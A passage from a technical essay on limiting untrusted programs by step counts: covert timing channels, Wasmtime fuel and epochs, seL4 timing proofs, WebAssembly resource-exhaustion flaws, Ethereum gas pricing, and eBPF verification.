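That is enough to reveal a six-digit security code. A program that knows the code can wait for the corresponding number of steps and then stop, without sending or writing anything. If its waiting loop takes three steps per pass, it has only about a third as many stopping times to choose from, but it can still signal more than 18 bits.

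For larger secrets, we can measure how much the leak helps an attacker guess. Smith, who works on measuring information flow, defines a secret's *vulnerability* as the probability that an attacker guesses it on the first try. With T + 1 outcomes, the attacker can prepare a different guess for each one, so the vulnerability rises by a factor of at most T + 1. For a random 64-bit key and a limit of a million steps, it can rise from 1 in 2⁶⁴ to about 1 in 2⁴⁴.

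Several runs may reveal more. If the program can send a different part of the key each time, four runs are enough for all 64 bits. But the program needs some way to distinguish the runs. Without memory, a clock, random numbers or a changing input, it takes the same number of steps every time, and the observer learns nothing new from repeating the run. Lampson likewise requires a confined program to keep no memory from one call to the next.

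An observer who sees only whether a run timed out learns at most one bit from it. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues warn in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* that tools for analysing information flow often permit leaks through whether a program terminates, and that these leaks can be larger than they seem. For example, a program can print 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, then enter an endless loop when it reaches the secret. A step limit ends the loop, but by then the last number printed has already revealed the secret.

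Lampson's remedy is to let the customer decide in advance what the observer will see, and to make the program's behaviour match. For example, the customer might fix the bill, and the system might hide the program's real activity by slowing it down or making unnecessary disk accesses. With a step limit, the host could charge every run for T steps and release every result when step T would have finished. An observer who can't see the results would then learn at most whether the run timed out, but every run would cost as much as the longest.

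A less demanding option is to allow a small leak. If the host reports only the number of steps rounded up to a power of two, a limit of a million steps leaves 22 possible outcomes, including the timeout, or about 4.5 bits of information.

### What counting steps hides

The time a program takes in seconds depends partly on the machine, and this can reveal what other programs are doing. Stefan, Buiras and colleagues, in *Eliminating Cache-Based Timing Attacks with Instruction-Based Scheduling* (2013), demonstrated this on Hails, a system for running untrusted web applications on private data. Their attack uses three threads, which are parts of a program that take turns on one processor:

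1. The first thread knows a secret bit. If the bit is 1, it fills the processor's cache (a small, fast memory) with its own data. Otherwise it does nothing.
2. The second reads a list that was in the cache and then prints 1. This takes longer if the first thread has pushed the list out.
3. The third waits for a fixed number of steps and then prints 0.

The order of the two printed digits reveals the secret bit. The attack leaked only 0.75 bits per second but revealed all the collaborators on a private project in less than a minute.

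The attack worked because Hails gave each thread a fixed amount of time per turn, so a thread that had to wait for memory got less done in its turn. Stefan and colleagues changed the turns to a fixed number of instructions, about 37 million, which took roughly 10 milliseconds on their machine. The state of the cache no longer affects how many instructions a thread completes in a turn, so the digits always come out in the same order. Most of their test programs ran as fast as before, and the rest slowed by about 1%. The method works only on a single processor core, since threads on different cores could still race each other. It also does not protect against an observer outside the machine who has a clock.

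That observer is hard to deal with because the time at which a system does something visible can in principle encode an unlimited amount of information, as Zhang, Askarov and Myers point out in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*. Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010) showed in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* that a suitable mechanism for delaying outputs can keep the leak below any chosen bound, though it reduces performance.

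The system described in *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (Wu and Ford, 2015) limits how much information programs can leak through timing. Deterland runs a complete operating system, such as Linux, and replaces its clocks with a count of the instructions executed, so the programs inside have no precise clock for timing one another. It holds back all outputs and releases them in batches at regular intervals. An outside observer can learn from their timing only whether the machine completed its quota of instructions in time for each release, which is at most one bit per interval. The limit is therefore 1,000 bits per second with an interval of 1 millisecond, and 10 bits per second with an interval of 100 milliseconds. Longer intervals leak less but slow the system's responses, because a program has to wait two or three intervals for the result of each disk or network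 operation.

If the quota is small enough that the machine always completes it in time, the batches leave on schedule and reveal nothing about the hardware's speed, though the processor is idle much of the time. But a program can still leak a secret by putting its output in the third or seventh batch depending on the secret's value. Counting steps hides variations in how long each step takes, but not how many steps the program takes, and because the count is exact, an observer who can see it receives the signal without noise.

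## How do real systems count steps and stop a program?

Simulating an untrusted program one step at a time, as the wrapper W does, is slow. Many hosts instead translate the program into machine code and let the processor execute it directly. These hosts need a way to take control back from the running program.

### Interpreters

An interpreter works much like W. It can lower a counter on every pass through its main loop and stop the program exactly at the limit. Wasmi, a WebAssembly interpreter, has an optional fuel counter and a table of how much fuel each instruction uses.

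Updating the step counter takes little time compared with everything else an interpreter does for each instruction. *Extending Lifetime of Embedded Systems by WebAssembly-based Functional Extensions Including Drivers* (2025) collects measurements from microcontrollers, the small processors inside appliances and sensors, where WebAssembly programs took between 1.14 and 36.15 times as long as native code. Interpreted programs typically took more than ten times as long, and only programs compiled in advance came close to native speed.

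### Counters inserted by a compiler

A compiler translates the whole program before it runs and can add instructions that count steps, a technique called *instrumentation*. Wasmtime, a widely used engine for running WebAssembly, does this when the host turns on fuel. Most WebAssembly instructions use one unit of fuel, and a few that only mark the structure of the code use none, according to the documentation for Crabbox, a tool that measures programs this way. The host can also change these amounts.

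The compiler can add one subtraction per *basic block* instead of one per instruction. A basic block is a stretch of code that the processor enters only at the top and leaves only at the bottom. If a loop's body is a single block of 12 instructions, the compiled program can subtract 12 once per pass.

It is enough to check the limit at the start of each function and on each pass through a loop, rather than after every subtraction, because a program without loops or repeated calls always ends. The program can overrun its limit by no more than the code between two checks.

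To save time, Wasmtime doesn't keep its count of fuel consumed exact at every instruction. If the program crashes, for example by dividing by zero, the count may be slightly wrong, but the limit still applies.

In *Metering options* (2024), a thread on Wasmtime's forum, the Wasmtime developer Chris Fallin wrote that the slowdown comes from counting instructions rather than from checking whether the limit has been reached. The program has to load the counter from memory, change it and store it again, and the load and the store take three or four processor cycles each. The check takes little time because the processor nearly always predicts its outcome correctly.

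Measurements by another developer, pepyakin, suggest that the checks can also slow a program noticeably. In small test programs in 2022, fuel added 24–34% to the running time with the checks and 10–25% without them. Removing the checks and keeping the counter permanently in a register (a storage slot inside the processor) cut the overhead to about 5%, though one test program ran slower with the register. *DTVM* (2025) describes an engine for blockchain programs that also reserves a register for the counter in one of its two compilation modes.

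*Enabling Real-Time Programmability for RAN Functions* (2026) gives more recent figures for small programs that help control mobile phone networks. A WebAssembly version with a fixed instruction budget used 28.91% more processing than the same program running directly on the machine, and a version in a container used 64.84% more. The WebAssembly figure includes all of WebAssembly's overhead, so counting instructions accounts for only part of it.

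### Computing Fibonacci numbers with 10,000 units of fuel

Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* demonstrates fuel with a program that computes Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. The program wastefully finds fib(n) by calling itself for fib(n − 1) and fib(n − 2), and each of those calls makes further calls.

The host supplies 10,000 units of fuel and calls fib(1). It prints the answer and the fuel consumed, resets the fuel to 10,000, and repeats this for fib(2), fib(3) and so on. Each number takes about 1.6 times as much work as the last. Eventually a call runs out of fuel, Wasmtime ends it with an out-of-fuel error, and the host prints which Fibonacci number the call was computing.

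Suppose a call that returns immediately uses 6 units, and a call that makes two more calls uses 14 units plus whatever those two use. Then fib(13) uses 7,526 units and fib(14) would need 12,186. The program therefore always fails at the same point in calculating fib(14), however fast the computer is.

If the host had supplied 10,000 units for the whole series instead of resetting the fuel, the calls up to fib(11) would have used 7,346 of them, and the program would have failed on fib(12). As with programs that rewrite themselves, a limit on each run does not cap the total work. *TrustMee* (2026) describes a system that has to run verification code that may come from attackers. The system limits each run with Wasmtime's fuel, but a practical deployment may also need to restrict how often anyone can start a run.

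### Ending the program or pausing it

When the fuel runs out, the host can either end the program or pause it. Ending it is like W returning TIMEOUT, and the host can't resume the run. If the host pauses the program, Wasmtime saves the program's state and returns control to the host, which can supply more fuel later.

Pausing lets a server that runs many programs on one processor give each program 10,000 units in turn, so that a long calculation doesn't hold up the short ones. But a program in an endless loop can pause and resume forever. Wasmtime's settings reference, *Struct Config*, recommends a timeout on the whole run. To get the same result every time, a host could limit the number of refills instead.

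### Epochs

Wasmtime offers *epochs* for hosts that only need to stop runaway programs, not stop them at an exact point. The engine keeps a single number, the current epoch, which the host increases at regular intervals, for example from a separate thread every millisecond. The compiled program compares the current epoch with its deadline at the start of each function and each loop iteration, without updating a counter of its own.

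Wasmtime's second example starts computing fib(100) and raises the epoch after one second. Finishing the computation by the same inefficient method would take more than 10²¹ calls, or about 36,000 years at a billion calls a second. The program stops soon after the first second, but how far it gets varies from run to run, as with any time limit.

The stop can also come early or late. Suppose the epoch changes every 10 milliseconds and a program's deadline is one change away. The program gets almost 10 milliseconds if it starts just after a change, but almost nothing if it starts just before one. A program can't avoid the check, but an instruction that copies a large block of memory checks the epoch only once, before it starts copying. Neither epochs nor fuel can interrupt a host call that is waiting.

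Wasmtime's developers say that epochs slow programs by around 10%, and that programs have run up to two or three times as fast with epochs as with fuel. If so, fuel can slow at least some programs far more than it did in pepyakin's tests. Instrumentation also makes programs larger. Chris Fallin (cfallin), who introduced epochs in *Add epoch-based interruption for coop* (2022), reported there that a version of SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine, took up 54 MB without instrumentation, 62 MB with epochs and 68 MB with fuel.

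In a discussion with fitzgen, posborne found that turning epochs off made programs about 2–15% faster, depending on the test. Later, in spring 2026, a contributor called erikrose reported that epochs slowed SpiderMonkey by 14.4% and proposed a faster check, in which the program reads from a particular page of memory and ignores the value. To stop the program, the host makes that page inaccessible, so the next read causes an error, which Wasmtime treats as a request to pause. The reads slowed SpiderMonkey by only 2.8%. The method was unfinished in November 2026, and like epochs, it can stop the same program at different places on different runs.

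Epochs suit services that run many short jobs for different customers. *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025) describes one such system, Limes, which uses epochs because fuel slows programs down more.

### Counters in the processor

Processors have built-in counters for events such as completed instructions, branches and cache misses. Engineers added them to help programmers find out why code is slow. A host can set a counter to interrupt the program after a chosen number of events, as Stefan and colleagues did to share a processor between threads. This needs no changes to the program and adds almost no overhead.

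The interrupt may arrive some instructions after the counter reaches its target. A host that needs an exact stop can set the interrupt to fire early and then run the last few instructions one at a time.

A more serious problem is that many of these counters are inaccurate. *HPCCFA* (2026), which uses them to check that a program has followed its expected path, treats counts of completed instructions and taken branches as the same on every run, and only counts of events such as cache misses as variable. But *Lightweight User-Space Record And Replay* (2016) reports that most counters are too unreliable for rr, a tool that records a program's run and replays it exactly so that programmers can study a bug. rr needs a count that is the same in the recording and the replay. The paper reports one satisfactory counter on Intel's Core processors, which counts completed conditional branches (points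 where the program chooses between two paths).

*Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017) reports that a count of all branches fails because, when a device interrupts the processor, the counter includes a branch that the program didn't make. Even the count of conditional branches varied under VMware, which runs several virtual computers on one machine, until users switched off one of its optimisations. *R5Detect* (2024) reports that some processors record too many events.

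rr's counter would also make a poor step limit for hostile programs, because it counts only conditional branches. An instruction that jumps unconditionally to itself would run forever without raising the count.

### Limits on processor time

An operating system can stop any program without counting its instructions. A hardware timer interrupts the processor, typically 100 to 1,000 times a second, and each time the operating system records how long the current program has been running and checks whether it may continue. This works for any machine code because the program itself doesn't need to contain any checks. The operating system already uses the timer to share the processor among programs, so enforcing a limit adds almost no overhead. The program stops at most a few milliseconds late.

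On Linux, a host can limit a program's processor time in whole seconds. At the first limit, the operating system sends a warning, which the program can catch. At a second, higher limit, it kills the program. For containers, the host usually sets a share of processor time instead, such as 50 milliseconds in every 100. A program that uses up its share has to wait for the next period, but it is not killed.

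A program that sleeps uses no processor time, so it could stay on the machine indefinitely under either kind of limit. The Go Playground's timer measures elapsed time, so it would stop the program.

Limits on processor time are harder to avoid when a program has to produce results on schedule. In aircraft, the ARINC 653 standard lets several programs share a computer by giving each one fixed slices of time. *Beyond Source Compatibility* (2026) suggests investigating whether fuel could replace these slices and divide the processor more finely. However, a million instructions can take very different amounts of time, because reading from main memory may take a hundred times as long as reading from the cache. Engineers would still have to work out the longest time each fuel budget could take.

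### When several machines must agree

All the computers in a blockchain run the same programs and must reach the same result, so blockchain engines such as DTVM add a fixed amount to a running count for each operation. With deterministic counting, either all the computers accept a payment or none of them does. If they stopped programs after one second instead, a program might finish and make a payment on a fast computer but time out on a slow one, which would reverse the payment. The two computers would then disagree about who owns the money.

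Counting is only one of the things that have to match. Wasmtime's *Deterministic Wasm Execution* lists several others:

- Clocks, files and other things a program can get from the host may differ between machines.
- A calculation with no meaningful result, such as zero divided by zero, produces a special value called NaN. Computers can store it as different patterns of bits, and a program can detect the difference.
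- A request for more memory may succeed on one machine and fail on another that has less to spare.
- Some instructions that process several numbers at once give different results on different processors.

The host can remove each of these differences, though doing so sometimes slows execution. Crabbox's developers say the machines must also use the same version and settings of Wasmtime to get the same fuel count.

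Machines can agree on the outcome of a run even if they stop it at different instructions, as pepyakin pointed out. Suppose each host counts steps exactly but checks the count only occasionally, and discards all results from any run that exceeds its limit. One machine may let such a run go slightly further than another, but both will reject it. The host also has to check the count at every host call and at the end of the run. Otherwise, a program already over its limit could still send a message or return an answer.

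Bills should be predictable too, so Fallin advised spino17 to charge customers by fuel rather than by time.

### How much of this has anyone proved?

W is short enough to check by hand. To trust a real host as much, we would need to know that its compiled code checks the counter in every loop and that the untrusted program can't change the counter.

In 2018, Conrad Watt translated WebAssembly's rules into the language of the proof assistant Isabelle and proved that a program never reaches a situation the rules don't cover if it passes the initial checks. WasmRef-Isabelle, a later interpreter, comes with a proof that it follows the rules. Wasmtime's developers test Wasmtime against WasmRef-Isabelle by running randomly generated programs on both and comparing the results.

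These proofs cover the WebAssembly standard, which doesn't include fuel, so they don't show that Wasmtime puts its fuel checks in the right places. They give more support to the claim that a program can't change the fuel counter, because the standard lets a program write only to its own memory and Wasmtime keeps the counter elsewhere. But a mistake in Wasmtime's compiler could still let a program write outside its own memory. In *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), the Bytecode Alliance, which maintains Wasmtime, announced a set of advisories and wrote that AI tools were now uncovering many classes of vulnerabilities.

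seL4 comes closer to a proved time limit. It is a microkernel, a very small operating system core, and in 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that its C code does what its specification requires. A newer version controls processor time through *scheduling contexts*, each of which has a budget and a period. With a budget of 2 milliseconds and a period of 10, a program can use at most a fifth of the processor, and a program without a scheduling context can't run at all. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the company Proofcraft finished the correctness proof for this version in 2026, for processors of the RISC-V type. The proof for 64-bit Arm processors was still to come.

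The proofs cover only some of the code. A later release, seL4 17.0.0, fixed security problems in parts of the kernel and in configurations that the proofs don't cover. Heiser (2026), one of seL4's creators, notes that even a correct C program depends on the compiler, which is hundreds of thousands of lines long and may not follow the interpretation of C used in the proofs.

Even a correct kernel may not immediately stop a program whose budget has run out. If the timer goes off while the kernel is handling another request, the kernel may have to finish part of that work first. To bound this delay, we need to know the kernel's *worst-case execution time*, the longest it can take before returning control to a program.

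Researchers first worked this out for seL4 in 2011. *High-assurance timing analysis for a high-assurance real-time OS* (Sewell, Kam and Heiser, 2017) later showed how to automatically find the maximum number of passes through every loop in the kernel. But the analysis requires figures for how long each instruction can take, and Arm stopped publishing them. The analysis tool also stopped being maintained, and the kernel changed. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues, 2026) explains that seL4 therefore lost its guarantees for hard real-time systems, in which a missed deadline counts as a failure.

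Sillitoe and colleagues have adapted another tool to analyse the new kernel on RISC-V. It takes about three hours to examine just over 11,000 lines of code, and gives a worst case of about 21 million processor cycles, or 21 milliseconds at a billion cycles a second. This estimate is rough for now because it uses placeholder figures: 3 cycles for an ordinary instruction, 100 for the slowest memory access, and at most 10 passes through any loop. Some of the kernel's loops have no fixed maximum, because they work through lists whose length depends on the system's configuration.

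Sillitoe and colleagues are studying CVA6, a RISC-V processor with a public design, to replace the assumed instruction times. They simulate each part of the processor on random inputs and record the longest delay, then use a proof tool to check that no input can take longer. They expect to finish in early 2027. The result will hold for the processor's design, so anyone who relies on it will still have to trust that the manufactured chip matches that design.

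## How can a program within its step limit still exhaust the machine?

A step limit bounds a program's running time only if there is also a bound on how long each step can take. If an untrusted program takes at most T steps and no step costs more than c, then

total cost ≤ T × c.

The cost can be in seconds, bytes or any other unit that adds up. With a limit of a million steps and at most 100 nanoseconds per step, the program finishes within a tenth of a second. Now suppose that one of the steps available to it is a host call that takes 10 milliseconds. A program that does little else could run for nearly 10,000 seconds, or almost three hours, without exceeding its limit. If a host call can wait forever for a reply from another computer, no c is large enough. (Programs that users load into the Linux kernel raise the same problem when they call slow helper functions.)

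The time a step takes can also depend on how much data it handles. A WebAssembly program's memory can usually grow to 4 GB, and a single instruction can copy a large block of it. If copying 2 GB takes 0.2 seconds, a million such copies take more than two days. The host can solve this by capping the size of a copy or by counting steps in proportion to the bytes copied. At one step for every 64 bytes, a 2 GB copy would count as about 31 million steps, so a program limited to a million steps couldn't perform it.

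### Memory, disk space, network and handles

If each step can write at most eight bytes, a step limit also limits how much a program can write. But a program can request a gigabyte of memory in one step. It can also open thousands of files in very few steps, and for each one the host has to keep a *handle*, a record that lets the program refer to the open file. Operating systems can keep only a limited number of handles.

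The processor is free again as soon as a program stops, but the program's files stay on disk until somebody deletes them, so a thousand short runs could fill the disk. Limits on each program may also fail to protect the machine if many programs run together. Four WebAssembly programs that each use their full 4 GB would take up all the memory of a 16 GB machine. The host therefore needs separate limits on memory, disk space, network traffic and handles, and has to consider what all its programs could use at once.

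### Unlimited memory through Wasmtime's host calls

In February 2026, Wasmtime's developers disclosed that Wasmtime did not properly limit how much memory the host would set aside at a program's request. The flaw, listed publicly as CVE-2026-27204, was in how Wasmtime handled host calls in WASI (the WebAssembly System Interface), a standard set of calls for things like files, clocks and random numbers.

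GitLab's *CVE-2026-27204* (2026) describes several ways a program could exhaust the machine within its step limit. The program could keep creating handles without end. In some calls, it could set the size of the temporary buffer that the host reserved for reading or writing, and in others it could make the host store an unlimited amount of data. It could also pass the host a very large piece of data to copy, and in some situations the memory used grew with the square of the data's size.

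The memory belonged to the host, so a limit on the program's own memory would not have covered it. Limiting fuel would not have helped much either, because requesting a huge amount of memory can take as few instructions as requesting a small amount. Wasmtime is written in Rust, where a failure to obtain memory normally ends the whole process, including any other programs running in it.

The developers added four limits:

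| Limit | What it caps | Default in Wasmtime 42.0.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Objects, such as handles, that a program may create for itself | 1 million |
| Host-call fuel | Data that a program may copy to the host in one call | 128 MiB |
| Random size | Random bytes that the host returns for one request | 64 MiB |
| HTTP fields size | Headers of a web request or response | 32 KiB |

Despite its name, host-call fuel is separate from the fuel that counts instructions. It limits the data copied in each call, but the total can still be large. A million calls that each copy 128 MiB would move about 134 terabytes, which would take nearly four hours at 10 GB a second. To limit running time too, a host must limit the total data copied or the number of calls.

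A new limit may break programs that used to exceed it, so the developers set the limits very high when they added them to older versions. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-27204* (2026) warns that these versions do not prevent the problem in their default configuration. People who run them have to choose lower limits themselves, whereas version 42.0.0 comes with the defaults in the table. RustSec's *Guest-controlled resource exhaustion in WASI implementations* (2026) nevertheless lists 24.0.6, 36.0.6, 40.0.4 and 41.0.4 as fixed versions, so a tool that only compares version numbers would report a host running 41.0.4 as fixed even if nobody had lowered the limits.

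Many hosts also offer their own host calls. Host-call fuel limits the data that programs can pass to these calls, but GitLab's entry advises the calls' developers to check whether a program can make them reserve memory in some other way.

### Slowing the disk with little processor time

A program can also exhaust a machine through host calls that work as intended. Yu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) studied this in Wasmtime and Wasmer, another popular WebAssembly engine, in *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers*. They built a tool that analyses each engine's source code to find which operating system functions a program can reach by making host calls. They used the results to identify calls that might use up a shared resource, then wrote test programs that made those calls continuously.

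They ran the tests on a computer with 16 GB of memory and a 1 TB hard disk, and measured how fast other software could read and write files in the meantime. These are some of the results for Wasmtime:

| What the test program did | Its processor use | Reading speed left (MB/s) | Writing speed left (MB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | – | 456.36 | 237.50 |
| Forced data onto the disk | 10.14% | 28.09 | 0.10 |
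| Created and deleted files | 4.45% | 6.48 | 4.08 |
| Wrote small blocks | 2.31% | 2.81 | 2.92 |
| Read large blocks | 0.09% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

An operating system usually holds file changes in memory and writes them to disk later. Databases and other programs that must not lose data may request an immediate write. When a program makes this request repeatedly, everything else that needs the disk has to wait.

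In the last test, the program used less than a thousandth of the processor's time, but the processor was about 42% busy in total, and the operating system accounted for nearly all of that. Yu and colleagues did not report how much fuel their programs used, but a program that spends almost all its time waiting for the disk executes few instructions, so a step limit could take a long time to stop it. They also consider fuel unsuitable for long-running server programs, since it would eventually cut them off.

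A program can also take up most of a network's capacity while using little of the processor. Wasmer lets programs open network connections, and a program that sent large packets reduced the speed available to others from 875 to 62 megabits a second while using 2.72% of the processor. Yu and colleagues did not repeat this test on Wasmtime because programs running on it could not start connections.

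The disk figures may be worse than they would be on many servers. A hard disk has to move a mechanical arm to reach different files, so it is slow at handling many small requests, and a solid-state drive might lose less speed. The tests also used Wasmtime 24.0.0, which predates the fix for CVE-2026-27204, but none of the four new limits caps how often a program may use the disk.

Linux already provides some of the remedies. The XFS file system can limit the disk space and number of files available to a program, and control groups, or *cgroups*, can limit its share of the processor, disk and network. Neither engine sets these up, so the person running the host has to.

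Yu and colleagues argue that cgroups are not enough, because they don't count all the work the operating system does for a program toward that program's limits. They suggest limiting how often a program may make certain requests, such as forcing data onto the disk. Banning these requests would break legitimate programs, but limiting them would require an expert to work out a suitable rate for each kind of application. The researchers also suggest monitoring inside the Linux kernel to trace each piece of work to the program that caused it. This could require extensive changes to the kernel and slow the machine down, so they recommend monitoring only the most sensitive resources.

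Sometimes the simplest remedy is to remove access to a resource rather than limit its use. Linux presents many devices as files in one folder, and a program with access to that folder can use up the machine's supply of terminal sessions, typically 4,096. After that, administrators can't log in remotely, even to stop the program. Few untrusted programs need this folder, so the host can usually withhold it.

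### Gas puts a price on each operation

Ethereum deals with unequal steps by charging different amounts of gas for different operations. Adding two numbers costs 3 gas. Reading a stored value for the first time in a transaction costs 2,100, because the computer may have to fetch it from disk. Each transaction has a gas limit, and so does each block, the batch of transactions the network processes together.

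To see what this guarantees, suppose that an operation of kind i takes cᵢ seconds and costs gᵢ gas, and let r be the largest value of cᵢ/gᵢ. No operation then takes more than r seconds per unit of gas. Adding up all the operations in a run with a gas limit of G gives

total time ≤ G × r.

If every operation counts as one unit toward the limit, this bound is the same as the earlier inequality. A program comes close to the bound by performing only the operation that uses the most resources per unit, so setting the units too low for a single operation can make the bound too loose to be useful. Ethereum has to set them correctly for well over a hundred operations.

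Suppose a host wants every run to finish within a second, so it sets a limit of 1 million gas, intending each unit to cover one microsecond. An addition takes a microsecond and uses 1 gas. A disk read takes 100 microseconds and should use 100 gas, but the host charges only 10. An attacker can therefore make 100,000 reads, which take 10 seconds. At the correct charge, the limit would have allowed only 10,000 reads, which take one second.

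This is hard to notice in ordinary use. A program that spends 1% of its gas on reads and the rest on additions takes 1.09 seconds, which looks like a small error in the estimate. The host could restore the one-second bound without changing any gas charges by lowering the limit to 100,000 gas, but programs that only do additions would then be stopped after a tenth of a second. If the host had instead overcharged for reads, at 1,000 gas each, the bound would still hold, but a program could make only 1,000 reads.

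### The attacks of 2016

In September 2016, attackers exploited an Ethereum operation called EXTCODESIZE, which looks up the size of another program on the blockchain. Ethereum charged 20 gas for it, although the computer often had to read from its disk to perform it. The attackers' transactions all stayed within their gas limits, but they used the operation about 50,000 times per block, and some blocks took 20 to 60 seconds to process. Ethereum normally produced a new block about every 15 seconds, so the network slowed down.

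Ethereum's developers responded in October with Ethereum Improvement Proposal 150 (EIP-150), which raised the gas charges for a set of operations. The charge for EXTCODESIZE went from 20 gas to 700, and the charge for reading a stored value went from 50 to 200. At the new rate, 50,000 uses of EXTCODESIZE would have used 35 million gas, several times as much as a block could hold.

EIP-150 also raised the gas charge for deleting a program from zero to 5,000. Attackers used this operation that autumn to create millions of empty accounts, which every computer that kept a full copy of Ethereum's records had to store. The accounts remained after the attack ended, and developers could remove them only after another upgrade in November.

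### Measuring the prices

Daniel Perez and Benjamin Livshits tested Ethereum's gas charges systematically in *Broken Metre* (2020). They found that the gas a program used poorly predicted the processor time or memory it needed, mainly because charges for storage made up most of the gas. They then wrote a search program that repeatedly combined and altered contracts (programs on the blockchain) and kept those that ran slowest per unit of gas. The resulting contracts ran on the order of a hundred times more slowly than typical ones. A weak computer might have been unable to keep up with a network running them.

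Ethereum has since changed the gas charges used in these measurements. The charge for reading a stored value rose again, from 200 gas to 800 in 2019 and then to 2,100 in 2021 for the first read in a transaction. That first read now takes 42 times as much gas as it did before the 2016 attacks. The charge keeps rising partly because the stored data keeps growing, which makes each item slower to find.

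The amount of gas charged for an operation can suit one resource and be badly wrong for another. *Rollups* are separate blockchains that process transactions and record the results on Ethereum. Some also prove mathematically that they processed the transactions correctly, which takes far more computing than processing them. *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) measured this extra work for each operation in processor cycles per unit of gas. The median was 369, but MODEXP, which raises large numbers to a power and takes the remainder, needed 2,962. Some operations that write to storage needed about one or less. If a rollup planned its capacity around the median, a transaction that did little besides MODEXP could require about eight times the expected work.

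*EVM Workloads in the Wild* (2026) found that the mix of operations people use also varies over time and between blockchains, and argues for pricing different resources separately. With a single gas price for everything, users who need a lot of storage compete for the same limit as users who need a lot of computation, even when the machine has plenty of one resource left.

### Ethereum's limits and prices in 2026

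Until December 2025, one Ethereum transaction could use all the gas in a block, which was about 45 million that October (Wahrstätter, *Fusaka Update*, 2025). An upgrade then limited each transaction to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, gas. Rebuffo and Wahrstätter (2024) had proposed the limit in *EIP-7825* to make denial-of-service attacks harder and the time needed to check a block more predictable. *EIP-7825 Empirical Report* (Ethereum Improvement Proposals, 2025) examined about 252 million past transactions and found that the limit would have affected 0.0383% of them. Nearly a fifth of those would have been affected only because their senders had requested more gas than necessary.

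The new limit reduces G in the inequality for one transaction but leaves r unchanged. An attacker can still fill a block with several transactions that use the same underpriced operation, so the worst case for a whole block is about the same as before.

Ethereum's developers also want to raise the block limit, eventually to 200 million gas. If r stayed the same, a 200-million-gas block could take more than four times as long as a block of 45 million. The developers of Geth, a widely used program for taking part in the Ethereum network, therefore call new prices critical to raising the limit safely. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam repricings* (2026), some operations are priced too low and others too high, which wastes capacity.

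The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, will change the prices again. One of its proposals, EIP-8038, raises the price of reading and changing stored data. The underpriced operations include EXTCODESIZE, which attackers used in 2016. *Glamsterdam*, the guide to the upgrade on Ethereum's website, explains that EXTCODESIZE needs two database reads, one for the account and one for the size of its program.

EIP-8037 raises the price of creating new data. Every computer that keeps a full copy of Ethereum's records has to store this data indefinitely, so the proposal sets a price per byte that should keep growth to about 120 GiB a year. It also counts gas for new data separately from gas for computation, so a developer can publish a large program without reaching the computation limit, and no one can use cheap computation to hide the cost of storage.

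Ethereum limits temporary memory by charging gas for it instead of setting a separate cap. For large amounts, the charge rises roughly with the square of the memory used. A single call that spent 16,777,216 gas on memory alone would get less than 3 MB.

Changing the gas charges for operations can break programs that rely on the old charges. Some contracts pass exactly 2,300 gas to another contract when they send it money, and what others do next depends on how much gas is left. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) describes a test that replayed past transactions with the new charges. Most gave the same result. Some ran out of gas but would have finished with a higher limit, and a small number failed even when the limit was much higher.

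In October 2026 the developers postponed a trial of the upgrade on Hoodi, one of Ethereum's public test networks, after a security company, ChainSecurity, found a few projects that would be vulnerable under the new prices (Ethereum Foundation, 2026). Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* that the developers decided on 26 November to go ahead without changing the proposals. They have not yet set a date for the main network, which still uses the 2021 prices for stored data. Ethereum's developers face much the same difficulty as Wasmtime's, because people build programs around whatever a host allows and a stricter limit may break those programs.

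### Setting a limit from the dearest step

A step limit should be based on the most resources a single step can use. The limit that keeps a run within one second is one second divided by the longest time any step can take, including every host call, on the slowest machine that has to meet the bound. If that time is 100 microseconds, the limit is 10,000 steps.

A step limit that assumes every step is as slow as the slowest may allow too few steps for useful work, so it helps to count expensive steps separately. Suppose ordinary steps take at most 5 nanoseconds and host calls at most 100 microseconds. A host could allow 100 million ordinary steps and 5,000 host calls. Each group would take at most half a second, so the run would end within a second. The host could instead set a single limit and give host calls more weight than ordinary steps, which would let a program that makes few host calls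 use the time for computation.

Either method requires a limit on the resources each host call can use. A call that handles data needs either a limit on the data's size or a step count that grows with it, and a call that waits needs its own timeout. Memory, disk space, network traffic and handles each need a cap that allows for all the programs on the machine. The host's operator should measure the resources that calls use again whenever the hardware, the software or the amount of stored data changes, because a step count that was right for a call in 2016 may be far too low ten years later.

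## Is it better to prove termination beforehand or to cut the program off?

eBPF is a facility for running small added programs inside the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Companies use it to filter network traffic, record what a server is doing and even decide which task a processor should run next. A program that loops forever inside the kernel could freeze the whole machine, so Linux checks each program when somebody loads it and rejects any that it can't show will stop. But programs that pass the check can still run for minutes, and developers have been working on ways to stop them partway.

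Stopping a kernel program is harder than stopping an ordinary one. Suppose a program takes a lock, which keeps other code from changing a shared list. If Linux killed the program before it released the lock, any other code that needed the list would wait forever. The program might also have reserved memory that nothing else would ever free.

eBPF's checks protect the kernel from mistakes more than from attacks. As Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, Linux and its major distributions have moved away from letting ordinary users load eBPF programs. New security flaws kept turning up in the checker, and it could not fully prevent Spectre attacks, which steal data by exploiting the way processors guess what to do next.

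### How the verifier explores a program

Linux checks eBPF programs with a component called the *verifier*. It simulates the program from the first instruction, but with incomplete information about the values. It might record only that one variable is between 0 and 63, or that another points to a network packet. At a branch, it follows one side and saves the other for later, unless the recorded information determines which way the program will go. If it reaches an instruction in a situation that an earlier path has covered, it skips the rest of the current path.

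At first, an eBPF program could have at most 4,096 instructions and could not jump backwards, so each instruction ran at most once and the program's length limited its steps. Since 2019 the verifier has also accepted loops that it can follow to the end. It simulates each iteration and rejects the program if it reaches the same state twice on one path, because the program might then loop forever.

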